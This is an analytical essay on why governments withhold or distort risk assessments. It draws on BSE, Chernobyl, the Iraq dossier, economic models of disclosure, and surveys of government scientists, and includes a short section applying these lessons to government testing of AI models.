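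British officials knew early on that people might be able to catch BSE. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* records that in early 1988 a senior official at the agriculture ministry told colleagues there was no evidence of human infection, "but we cannot say there is no risk". In February 1989, a scientific panel chaired by Sir Richard Southwood reported that a danger to people was most unlikely, but that the implications would be "extremely serious" if it was wrong. Ministers often repeated that the danger was most unlikely and left out the warning that followed.

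In 1989 the government banned the brain, spinal cord and some other cattle organs from human food as a precaution, but it kept telling people that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. That year a cat died of a similar disease, which made it harder to believe that BSE would stay in cattle. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people.

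A public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000, when more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying of the human form of the disease. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) found that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". Officials sincerely believed the risk to people was remote, and they were preoccupied with preventing an "alarmist over-reaction". The inquiry also rejected the idea that the ministry had a policy of favouring farmers over consumers, and thought most of those involved deserved credit.

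The BSE Inquiry called the government's campaign of reassurance a mistake. It found that the government had not told people that new scientific evidence made human infection look more likely, although it had not hidden the evidence itself. Some official statements also failed to explain that beef was safe only if slaughterhouses followed the precautions. The public therefore had most of the facts but not the government's current assessment of them. A freedom of information request might not have helped much, since the fault lay in what ministers chose to emphasise.

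The inquiry's finding about farmers rules out treating BSE as a simple case of a ministry protecting its industry. But the over-reaction officials feared was that people would stop eating beef, which would have ruined many farmers. An official in that ministry could protect the industry while sincerely believing he was only keeping the public calm, because the conflict of interest made needless alarm seem a much worse mistake than false reassurance.

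By then the government had moved responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency. According to Just Food, the agency promised never again to withhold vital information about food risks. In September 2001 the government published its response to the inquiry, which included a chapter on openness that ministers cited in Hansard (2001).

### Two kinds of ignorance

The harm from secrecy depended on who lacked the information. Withholding the American update mainly kept the public from judging a policy. The AEC and its engineers knew the figures, so releasing them would not have given reactor operators a reason to do anything differently. But in 1965 Congress extended the law that limited the industry's liability, and voters could not see how much damage the government's own scientists thought an accident might cause.

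At Chernobyl, the more urgent problem was that the operators didn't know about the rod problem. A clear confidential notice and a binding limit on raising the rods could have reached them without any public disclosure. Publication might have helped indirectly, because foreign engineers would have questioned the design. They worked out the rod problem quickly once they had data from the accident.

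BSE shows why governments can't always warn one group while reassuring another. According to the inquiry, the government failed to tell the people who carried out and enforced the precautions why BSE might be dangerous, and the widespread belief that it did not threaten human life made those people less rigorous. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that were meant to be ready for sale. Thousands of people worked in slaughterhouses and watched the same news as everyone else, so the government could hardly have convinced them that a scrap of spinal cord might kill someone while telling the public not to worry.

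### How far the comparison with AI holds

The conflict of interest carries over fairly well to AI. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business, and the British government that runs AISI also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. If either body finds that a popular model is dangerous, the news could hurt an industry its government is trying to help. This could affect what the public hears even if nobody lies. As with BSE, officials could publish the reassuring half of a judgement, or wait for more evidence before publishing the alarming half.

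Both kinds of ignorance could also arise with AI. The developer usually knows what the government found, but the hospitals, banks and software firms that build on the model may not. Rival developers whose models have the same weakness may not know either. These groups are the closest equivalents of Chernobyl's operators. Governments could warn some of them in confidence, but a popular model has too many users for a warning to stay confidential for long.

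A big difference with AI is that private developers hold most of the evidence. The AEC's own laboratory estimated casualties, and Soviet institutes and British government vets also worked for the state. AI testers depend much more on what companies let them see, especially about how a model was trained and how people use it. Even a fully candid government could therefore publish an assessment that misses the worst problem. Where access is voluntary, testers also have a reason to stay silent that the AEC did not have, because a company they embarrass might not cooperate next time.

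A government assessor that also promotes an industry can still be much better than none, provided that its sceptics can publish. The AEC promoted nuclear power in the industry's early years, but its experts were far more sceptical about reactor safety than the companies were. General Electric, which built reactors, put the chance of a certain kind of shutdown failure at less than one in 400 trillion. An adviser to the AEC called such a figure "entirely unreasonable" and backed the staff's estimate that shutdown systems would fail about once in 1,000 attempts.

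Separating promotion from assessment helps less than one might hope. The Soviet Union separated its nuclear regulator from the reactor-building ministry two years before Chernobyl, but the regulator was still too weak to enforce the rules. The American separation worked better, perhaps because the new regulator had real powers over the industry and faced campaigners who could sue.

AI models also change much faster than reactors. Chernobyl's operators could still have used the lessons of the Leningrad accident more than ten years later, because the basic design was the same. Many American reactors were still being planned or built when the AEC released its update after eight years. A government can make an AI evaluation nearly worthless to users by publishing it a few months late. The evaluation would still have some value if newer models shared any weakness it found, or if outsiders wanted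 to check how well the testers had judged the risk.

Governments might find it easier to admit flaws in AI models than in reactors, because models are replaced sooner. Soviet officials who admitted the RBMK's flaws would have faced years of expensive repairs to reactors that supplied much of the country's power. An AI developer can often add safeguards or replace a model much more cheaply, so bad news about a single model should be less threatening. A government would find it harder to admit a problem that affected every leading model and had no known fix.

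## Why officials hold back bad news: models of disclosure and blame

An official who promotes an industry has an obvious reason to prefer good news about it, but it is unclear why silence would protect anyone, since people could assume that a quiet government is hiding bad news. Economists have worked on this puzzle since around 1980, mostly by modeling sellers and buyers rather than governments and citizens. Their models are crude, but they identify conditions under which silence benefits those who withhold information, and a government or parliament could change some of those conditions fairly easily.

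### Why silence ought to fail

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. Buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in each box. He may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. So he does best by stating the true number.

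The same reasoning applies to an official with a risk assessment. Suppose the assessment scores the country's safety from some danger between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and the official wants the public to think the country as safe as possible. Before hearing anything, the public expects a score of 50, so an official with a higher score publishes it. The public then takes silence to mean a score below 50, or 25 on average, so officials with scores between 25 and 50 publish too. The average for those still silent falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only an official with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

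Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misreport them. He described the buyer's best attitude as "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable.

In Milgrom's model, buyers can detect any withholding, and in Grossman's they can check every statement afterwards at no cost, for example by counting apples. Readers of a government risk assessment often can't do either. A single outcome can't show whether a 40–50% chance of ecosystem collapse was the right estimate. People who read a softened summary may not realise that a longer version exists, so they have no reason to be sceptical of the summary.

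### When nobody knows whether an assessment exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about forecasts that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford University teaching slides, gives Dye's answer. Investors don't know whether a manager has any information, and a manager without any cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and appear to have no news.

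To apply this to the safety scores, suppose that an assessment exists with probability p. If it exists, the official publishes any score above some threshold t and withholds the rest. The public may then hear nothing for either of two reasons. There may be no assessment, which has probability 1 − p and leaves expected safety at 50. Or the official may be hiding a score below t, which has probability p × t/100, and such scores average t/2. Weighting the two averages by their probabilities gives the safety that the public should expect after silence:

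[(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)]

An official whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet, so this expression has to equal t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives t² = (1 − p)(100 − t)². Taking square roots and solving for t gives:

t = 100√(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that an assessment exists | Officials withhold scores below | Chance that silence means concealment |
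|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

When there is a 50% chance that an official has an assessment, one with a score of 10 gains a lot by staying silent, because the public assumes a score of 41. An honest official with no assessment is worse off, because the public would assume 50 if no one hid low scores. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) states the general principle that, for a given threshold, the more likely someone is to have information, the more likely their silence is concealment.

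Even slight public doubt that an assessment exists lets officials hide bad results. When the public is 99% sure that one exists, officials can still hide the worst 9% of scores, which matter most for catastrophes. The public would have to be 99.99% sure to reduce that share to 1%.

Rumours rarely create that much certainty, but if a government announces that it has commissioned an assessment, p is effectively 1 and the threshold falls to zero. The announcement has to come before anyone knows the result, because an official who already has bad news will not want to make it. This is the main theoretical argument for a public register of evaluations. By the same logic, any statement that casts doubt on whether an assessment exists gives a government some protection. The environment department's reply that it had no record of its "futures" report could have had this effect even if it was an honest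 mistake.

Australia's unpublished climate intelligence assessment does not fit Dye's explanation, because everyone knows that it exists. Something else must be making silence attractive.

### The cost of publishing

The simplest addition to the model is a penalty for publishing an assessment, which may offend an ally, help an attacker or start an argument that ministers would rather avoid. Suppose the penalty is c points on the same scale as the safety scores. The official publishes only if his score minus c is higher than the score people would assume from silence. If he withholds scores below a threshold T, the withheld scores average T/2, so T − c = T/2, and T = 2c. With a penalty of 10, he withholds scores below 20. With a penalty of 40, he withholds scores below 80, and with a penalty of 50 or more he never publishes.

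In this version, a government may withhold an assessment even when the public knows for certain that it exists. Silence no longer proves that the news is terrible, because at a cost of 40 the average withheld score is a middling 40. This partly defends the Australian government. But the public usually can't observe the cost, so a government can exaggerate it and use a vague appeal to national security to hide bad scores among ordinary ones.

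Moving sensitive passages to a restricted annex lowers the cost of publishing the rest. If the cost falls from 40 to 5, the official withholds only scores below 10. A government that refuses to separate those passages keeps its own cost high, perhaps deliberately.

Smith also points out that a company facing such costs would prefer to commit itself never to disclose. Disclosure raises investors' opinion after good news and lowers it after bad news. These changes cancel out on average, so the company can expect to pay the cost and gain nothing. A government can make that commitment by law, and Australia's complete FOI exemption for its Office of National Intelligence comes close. Such a commitment may still harm society, because other people could have used the information.

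Real managers often disclose bad news, and Smith cites a 2020 study which found that models of voluntary disclosure like these could not explain how often. Managers may disclose it because they want a reputation for being frank or fear that investors will sue them for staying silent. Officials can want such a reputation too, but a citizen can rarely sue a minister for failing to publish a warning.

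### Tests that nobody runs

A law that required officials to publish every assessment could lead them to commission fewer. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 how this can happen with product tests. When sellers are free to keep results private, buyers treat silence as a sign of a bad result, so sellers might as well test and publish. But if the law requires sellers to publish every result, buyers believe those who say they haven't tested, so sellers can safely skip the test.

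Using the safety scores again, suppose that half of all officials can commission an assessment but lose 10 points by doing so, and the other half cannot commission one.

- If officials may withhold results, the public assumes 41 when it hears nothing. An official who commissions an assessment has a 41% chance of a score below that, which he hides, and a 59% chance of a higher one, which averages 71. His expected standing is about 59, a gain of 17 over having no assessment. That is worth 10 points, so he commissions it.
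- If officials must publish, the public trusts silence and assumes 50. The official's expected score from an assessment is also 50, so he would pay 10 points for nothing. He does not commission it.

When officials can choose whether to publish, the public sees a result about 29% of the time, and always a fairly good one, but when they must publish, they stop testing and the public sees no results. Real officials would not all stop testing, because they also use assessments to make decisions. In the model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012), companies that must publish still do some research on the dangers of their products, because the results help them set prices, but they do less than companies that may stay silent.

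Less testing does not always do harm. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who are allowed to keep quiet have too much incentive to look for information, and that it was better to make them disclose what they found. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that compulsory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result if owners know more than buyers before they investigate. Officials are usually in a similar position, since they have some idea of what an assessment will find.

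Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. They argue that companies test more when they can choose what to disclose, and therefore reveal more good news, which may outweigh the harm from hidden bad news. This is a weak argument for letting governments withhold assessments of catastrophes, since the public needs the bad news much more than the good.

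They also observe that if a government could perfectly control how much companies test, it should make them publish everything. In practice, required tests tend to be narrow. American manufacturers have to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. They have to test mattresses against a flame for 30 minutes but don't have to check whether the smoke is toxic. A legal duty to assess catastrophic risks could be just as narrow, with officials answering only the question in the statute.

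*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) offers a better argument for some privacy. In its model, a company tests a drug that is already on sale, and a regulator with a higher safety standard decides whether to withdraw it. If the regulator sees every test, the company may stop testing early, because mildly worrying results could lead the regulator to withdraw a drug that the company still considers safe enough. If testing is private, the company keeps testing and reports results bad enough that it also wants the drug withdrawn, so the regulator learns about the worst dangers.

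This holds only when the company and the regulator have quite different standards and the regulator starts out inclined to keep the drug. When their standards are close, the company tests just as much with the regulator watching, and secrecy only lets it mislead the regulator. Herresthal also assumes that a company facing conclusive evidence of danger wants the same outcome as the regulator, which seems optimistic for a minister whose career depends on the policy.

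Her model applies fairly directly to AI developers that voluntarily let governments test their systems and might stop if every result had to be published.

### When watching experts makes their advice worse

Publication can also change what experts tell the government. In the model in Prat (2005), *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, an employer always benefits from seeing how an expert's recommendation turns out, but seeing the recommendation as well can make the advice worse, because experts want to look competent.

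In a version of Prat's numerical example adapted to risk analysts, a threat is equally likely to be real or not, and half the analysts are good. A good analyst always recognises a real threat but can only guess when there is no threat, while a bad analyst guesses every time. The analysts do not know which kind they are.

Suppose the employer eventually learns the truth and can see what each analyst advised. If the threat was real, an analyst who denied it must be bad, while one who reported it has a two-thirds chance of being good. If there was no threat, each analyst has a one-half chance of being good, whatever they advised. Reporting a threat therefore never looks worse than denying one and sometimes looks better, so even an analyst whose own evidence points to no threat will report one. All analysts then report a threat, and they are right half the time. If the employer learns only whether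 the advice was right, analysts do best by following their own evidence, and they are right five times in eight.

The experts in this example exaggerate the danger. If good analysts were better at recognising safety instead, everyone would offer reassurance. Advice is distorted only if one kind of finding is much better evidence of ability than the other. If good analysts could also recognise the absence of a threat at least three times in four, they would all give honest advice while being watched, and the employer could more easily tell who was good.

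This is a more precise argument for protecting advice than the usual appeal to candour. Prat notes that more than 30 countries with open government laws allow some secrecy while officials are still making a decision. His reasoning suggests that governments should release advice once its results are visible. But the results of a warning about a catastrophe may not be visible for decades, or until the disaster happens. Governments can partly avoid this delay by publishing an agency's final assessment without saying which analyst argued for what, since the experts in Prat's model worry about their own reputations.

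Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, show that even seeing the results can do harm when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. If the chance of a flood is 5%, an analyst who wants to be proved right should predict no flood, and will be right 95% of the time. But the government would much rather have an analyst whose warning prompts it to build a flood wall.

### Blame

Unlike a seller, a government may have to act on what it finds. The American political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. The strategies he listed for avoiding blame include keeping an awkward issue off the agenda and passing the decision to someone else.

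Christopher Hood, a British scholar of government, argues in *The Blame Game* (2011) that people blame an official only if they believe that a harm was avoidable and that the official was responsible for it. A published warning makes both beliefs more likely, because it shows that the government knew about the danger and often identifies the department in charge. Ministers then have to spend money or explain why they won't, and if the disaster happens, an inquiry has a dated record of what they were told.

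This matters most for rare disasters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose publishing a warning immediately causes a minister 10 units of trouble. Withholding it causes 100 units, but only if the disaster happens while the minister is in office and the document then comes out. If the disaster has a 5% chance of happening in that time and the document has a 50% chance of coming out afterwards, withholding causes 2.5 units of trouble on average, so the minister keeps quiet. If the disaster had a 50% chance, the average would be 25 units and the minister would publish.

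Unlike ministers, analysts don't have to fund a response to the risks they report, and a record of having warned people protects them. Fear of blame may therefore lead analysts to warn too often, while the ministers who clear their work want fewer and milder warnings. If so, most conflicts should arise at clearance, which is when Downing Street reportedly blocked the ecosystem assessment.

That case also shows a weakness in the theory. If work on the assessment began under the previous government, as Mary Creagh believed, ministers could have published it and blamed their predecessors. A defender of the theory can reply that the new government would still have had to pay for a response. That is plausible, but a theory that can explain both publication and secrecy is hard to disprove. It is more useful for making predictions in advance, for instance that governments will withhold more assessments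 when the remedy is expensive and clearly their job.

### Allies, markets, elections and rival departments

Officials rarely withhold bad news only to avoid blame. A government may not want to embarrass an ally, which is possibly why the United States demanded the retraction of the famine alert on northern Gaza. It may fear that the news will hurt a market, as British officials feared for beef during the BSE crisis. Before an election, it may want to deny its opponents a damaging statistic, as one might suspect of the American decision to end the hunger survey. Departments also compete with each other, as American agencies did over who was in charge during the Crimson Contagion exercise. A department whose approval is needed can delay or weaken a finding that would give a rival more money or power.

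Documents seldom prove why a government withheld an assessment, but what it withheld and for how long can suggest a motive. A government that fears offending an ally should withhold only the passages about that country. If it fears a market panic or an election defeat, it should become more willing to publish once the danger or the vote has passed. Rivalry between departments should produce a text that several of them have weakened in different places. None of these motives explains very well why a government would withhold a whole assessment for years. In that case, it becomes more likely that the government wanted to avoid having to act.

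### The dossier on Iraqi weapons

Officials sometimes play dangers up, so a dislike of alarming findings cannot alone explain what they disclose. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that drew on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body of senior officials that assesses intelligence for ministers. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Six months earlier, the committee had privately told ministers that the intelligence was "sporadic and patchy".

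The dossier also stated that Iraq could have some of these weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them. It did not explain that the claim probably referred to short-range battlefield weapons, and some newspapers took the claim to mean that missiles could reach British bases in Cyprus. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles.

Emails released by a later inquiry under the judge Lord Hutton document one of the edits. A draft said that Saddam was prepared to use chemical and biological weapons if he believed his regime was under threat. Blair's chief of staff, Jonathan Powell, pointed out that this supported the argument that an invasion would create the danger. The committee's chairman, John Scarlett, then had the passage rewritten without that condition. Like the doubts Philip Cooney added to American climate reports, this deletion made the text fit government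 policy better.

In July 2004, a review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found no evidence of deliberate distortion. But it concluded that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, that the dossier left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was, and that readers could have believed the intelligence was much firmer than it was. It also said that the dossier should not have included the 45-minute claim without explaining what it meant.

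Butler's review attributed part of the error to analysts' fear of repeating an earlier mistake, rather than to the government's wish to justify its policy. The analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War, so they made cautious worst-case estimates. Later readers saw these estimates without the caveats and treated them as the most likely truth. This explains why the committee's private judgements were too alarming, but not why the public version was more certain than those judgements.

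The disclosure models fit the dossier if "good news" for an official means whatever finding supports the policy. In 2002, that was the finding that Iraq was dangerous. The government published the evidence of danger and withheld the doubts. Readers could not check secret intelligence, so they could not properly apply Milgrom's scepticism. Anyone using these models therefore has to work out which finding would suit the government before looking at what it published.

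A government may gain from raising alarm about AI as well as from offering reassurance. It might disclose the dangers of a foreign company's model but withhold the same dangers in a domestic one, so publishing many alarming assessments would not prove that its evaluators were candid.

Butler's review recommended that the Joint Intelligence Committee's chair be someone senior, beyond influence and probably in their last job. Although this would not have stopped Blair from writing the foreword, it would reduce the career worries in Prat's model, because a chair with no hope of promotion has less reason to please anyone.

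## Surveys and experiments on officials, voters and the public

Every known case of a withheld assessment came to light because someone leaked it, requested it, sued for it or held an inquiry. Nobody can count the assessments that stayed hidden, so a list of known cases can't show how common withholding is. It can also mislead people about which governments withhold the most. If one government withholds 20 assessments and five leak, while another withholds five and a public inquiry exposes them all, outsiders see five cases in each country. Britain's record looks bad partly because Britain has a freedom of information law and held a very thorough Covid-19 inquiry.

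Surveys partly solve this problem, because researchers can ask officials about things that never reached the press. Experiments can test the usual arguments for secrecy, such as the claims that publicity makes advisers timid and that frightening news makes people panic.

### What government scientists report

PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013) reports the best-known survey, a poll that Canada's largest scientists' union commissioned of its members in the federal government. In the United States, the Union of Concerned Scientists has surveyed federal scientists every few years since the mid-2000s. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) analyses the 2018 survey, and the group's own *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023) covers the 2022 survey. *Consequences of information suppression in ecological and conservation sciences*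 (Driscoll, Garrard and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of Australian ecologists in government, industry and universities.

| Survey | Invited | Took part | Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPSC, Canada, 2013 | 15,398 | 4,069 (26%) | Aware of cases where their department "suppressed or declined to release information" and so gave a misleading impression | 48% |
| Goldman and colleagues, US, 2018 | 63,248 | 4,211 (7%) | Consideration of political interests hinders their agency's science-based decisions | 83% at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 32% at the Food and Drug Administration |
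| Union of Concerned Scientists, US, 2022 | 46,616 | 1,828 (4%) | "Asked or told to omit certain words" because they were politically contentious | 26% |
| Driscoll and colleagues, Australia, 2018–19 | Open advertisement | 220, including 79 in government | Employer unduly modified their work | 34% of those in government |

The Canadian figure of 48% needs careful interpretation because the statement combined suppressing information with declining to release it, which a department may do for good reasons. It also asked whether scientists were aware of cases, so thousands of them could have had the same few well-publicised incidents in mind. Questions about personal experience gave lower figures. In the PIPSC poll, 37% said that managers or press officers had stopped them answering a question from the public or the media in the past five years, and 24% said that someone had often or sometimes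 asked them to exclude or alter technical information for non-scientific reasons. The 24% includes requests from businesses and campaigners. For requests from managers and political staff alone, the figure was 19%.

Self-selection is a bigger problem, because about three-quarters of the Canadians did not reply, and people with a grievance had more reason to. The union gave a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, but that allows only for chance in drawing a random sample, not for differences between people who reply and people who don't.

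The share of all invited Canadians who knew of a case could be anywhere from about 13%, if none of those who didn't respond knew of one, to about 86%, if all of them did. For the American question about omitting words in 2022, the range is 1% to 97%. The true figures are unlikely to be near either end, and the bias could go in either direction, since a frightened scientist might not want to answer a survey sent to a work email address.

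These surveys are decent evidence that interference happens in many agencies, but a poor guide to how often. Goldman and colleagues warn that their results are not representative, and Driscoll and colleagues say theirs cannot show what proportion of ecologists have experienced constraints. But 456 American scientists reported in 2022 that someone had asked or told them to leave out words. Unless most of them were mistaken or lying, known cases are a small part of the total.

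Comparisons within a survey are more trustworthy than the totals, because much the same bias should affect the groups being compared. In Australia, 34% of government respondents and 30% of those in industry reported undue changes to their work, compared with 5% in universities. Part of this large gap may exist because government scientists who can't complain in public are especially keen to complain anonymously. Of the 62 government respondents who commented on their employer's written policies, half thought them reasonable, many because they felt an agency needs to give a consistent message.

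The American surveys also cast doubt on counts of known cases as a measure of censorship. The Union of Concerned Scientists documented 19 "attacks on science" in President Obama's eight years and 206 in President Trump's first four. But the share of scientists who said they had been told to omit words was 23% in 2018, under Trump, and 26% in 2022, after he had left office, according to Government Executive's *Federal Scientists Are Feeling More Empowered Under Biden* (2023).

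Other answers changed a lot. The share of EPA respondents who thought political interests hindered science-based decisions fell from 83% to 48%. Perhaps agencies avoid contentious words under any president, while the dramatic interventions that journalists notice happen only at times. The samples also differed, and the response rate was even lower in 2022, so a three-point difference means very little.

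In a 2013 survey by the Canadian union PIPSC, 90% of respondents said they could not speak freely to the media about their work. Justin Trudeau's government promised in 2015 to let them, and the rules changed. When the union repeated the question for *Defrosting Public Science*, the share had fallen to 53%. That is a big improvement, but the remaining share suggests that managers kept their old habits after the rules changed. *Canadian scientists are still being muzzled and that risks undermining climate policy*, published in The Conversation, reports that 92% of environmental researchers surveyed had experienced interference "in some form". The breadth of the question helps explain the high figure, which also includes interference by companies and universities.

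### American surveys since 2025

The US government used to run a much larger survey of its own staff, which asked whether they could disclose a suspected violation of the law "without fear of reprisal" (OPM, 2024). The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civil service, cancelled the survey in August 2025, when many federal employees were losing their jobs.

The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, ran a replacement survey that November and December. Only 22.5% of respondents were confident that they could report a violation without retribution. The Partnership warns against comparing this directly with the official results. Its *Data Dashboard* says that all permanent, civilian, career employees could take part. Of these around two million employees, 11,083 responded. Forrester's *Will The New Federal Government Employee Survey Meet Agency Needs?* adds that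 anyone could open the link and that unions were helping to run the survey. Those unions were fighting the administration over job cuts, so they probably reached many of its angriest critics.

The question was also about breaking the law, but withholding a risk assessment is usually legal. An employee who feels safe reporting a crime may not feel safe objecting to a minister's decision to withhold an assessment.

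Scientists outside government have become more cautious too. The American Society of Naturalists' *A technical report on the impacts of federal policies* (2025) analysed 1,392 responses to a survey that scientific societies emailed to 35,166 members. About 48% reported a chilling effect on free speech, though only 9% worked or had recently worked for the federal government. Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* describes another survey, in which 43% of 280 university scientists reported warning students or collaborators to be careful about what they said publicly. Governments depend on such people to write and review assessments, as hundreds did for the US National Climate Assessment, so their caution could eventually affect what governments know.

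### Does publicity make experts less frank?

The best test of the chilling effect comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, amid pressure from a congressman, members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and later extended the policy to new ones, with a five-year delay.

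The speakers in the earlier transcripts therefore thought no outsider would ever read their words, while those in the later ones knew that outsiders would. Alan Greenspan, the committee's chair, had told Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018) covers the 19 members serving at the time of the change, over roughly four years on either side of it. Hansen, McMahon and Prat counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used software that sorts text into topics to measure how wide a range of topics each member discussed and how closely he or she followed the group.

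Greenspan was partly right. When discussing what to do about interest rates, members spoke about 30% more words after the change, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They also quoted 45% more numbers. The meetings had become more like a series of prepared speeches. However, the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions, and the economy had also changed.

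To isolate the effect of publicity, Hansen and colleagues compared members with long and short careers in the Federal Reserve system. Publication should affect newcomers most, because they have more of a reputation still to make. In the session on the state of the economy, for which members spend weeks preparing, publicity led newcomers to use more figures and cover more topics, which suggests that they prepared harder. In the policy session, where Greenspan spoke early and the others had to react, publicity made newcomers more conformist. They spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

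The researchers then measured whose topics other members, especially Greenspan, later took up. Newcomers became more influential after the change. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit from preparation was probably at least as important as the harm from conformity. Their measure covers only what members talked about, though, so it can't show whether the committee set better interest rates. Earlier researchers had found mostly harm, but they were not looking for better preparation. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage reported in 2008 that members disagreed openly with the chair less often after the change, and laboratory experiments have also produced conformity.

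Prat, who helped write the study, had earlier modelled how experts can give worse advice when they are watched, and the policy session fits his model fairly well. The benefits appeared in the prepared session, which is most like a written risk assessment. This supports the distinction made over Exercise Cygnus by Britain's Information Commissioner, who ordered the release of planning papers but protected the minutes of simulated meetings.

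A study of Britain's Freedom of Information Act bears more directly on government departments, but its method was weaker. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London published it in 2010, five years after the Act came into force. They interviewed officials, surveyed people who had made requests, and analysed press coverage. They found that the Act had made the government more open and accountable, and saw little evidence that it made officials write less frankly. Officials who kept thinner records tended to blame lack of time, leaks or a general shift towards making decisions informally. Some were more worried about being caught without a record than about having to release one.

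Some senior politicians disagree. Tony Blair, whose government passed the Act, called himself a "nincompoop" for it in his memoirs, because he thought ministers and officials could no longer discuss options frankly. In 2012 a committee of MPs heard similar complaints from other former ministers and officials, but could not conclude with certainty that the Act had a chilling effect.

Interviews are a poor way to detect this effect, because officials would have to admit to bad practice and researchers can't examine memos that officials chose not to write. However, officials who disliked the Act had good reason to give examples of the harm it did, and they gave few.

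Analysts may be more afraid of their own superiors than of the public. Among the Australian government respondents, 82% named senior managers and 63% named the minister's office as reasons for staying out of public debate. Speaking in public is different from writing frankly in private, but respondents also reported undue changes to internal communications. If analysts mainly fear their superiors, secrecy will do little to make them write more frankly, because their superiors see the document either way.

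### Do voters punish neglect?

Withholding a warning might hurt a minister at a later election if voters punished governments that failed to prepare. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with votes for the president's party in elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparation.

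Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of future damage. But between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of about $3 billion a year on relief and only about $195 million on preparedness. The estimate depends on assumptions about how long the benefits last, and governments don't distribute disaster money at random, so it could be quite inaccurate. Even if each dollar of preparedness spending prevented only a few dollars of damage, though, voters were giving presidents a poor incentive.

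This may be because preparation is hard to see. A family notices a relief cheque, but not the flood that a wider drain prevented. Voters do respond to obvious neglect. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found in 2011 that voters punished presidents who rejected a governor's request for disaster aid, and rewarded the governor who had asked for it. A published assessment could also make neglect easier to see, which gives a minister who doesn't intend to act a good reason to resist publication.

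Voters can reward disaster relief for years. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller studied the German government's response to the Elbe flood of August 2002, weeks before a national election. They estimated that the response raised the governing party's vote share by about seven percentage points in the affected areas. About a quarter of that gain remained at the next election, in 2005, and it had disappeared by 2009. A politician can therefore expect more reward for generous relief than for preventing the damage in the first place.

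None of these researchers tested whether publishing a risk assessment changes votes. Their results fit the theory that ministers withhold warnings to avoid blame, but a minister who hides nothing could also neglect preparation because it wins no votes.

### Frank messages and public trust

Governments sometimes fear that bad news will make people stop trusting them. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested this in 2021 through experiments on Covid-19 vaccine messages with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages, while others read specific facts about a vaccine, either favourable or unfavourable.

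People who read unfavourable facts about the vaccine became less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it reduced their trust and made them more likely to believe conspiracy theories. The British government gave this kind of reassurance about beef during the BSE crisis.

The drop in willingness gives officials a real argument for caution. If an accurate message puts people off a good vaccine, some of them may die. The researchers measured intentions and trust right after people read a short text, and nobody knows how long either effect would last if opponents of the vaccine repeated the unfavourable facts every day. The argument for caution applies much less to a general risk assessment, because officials who publish one aren't usually asking the public to accept anything.

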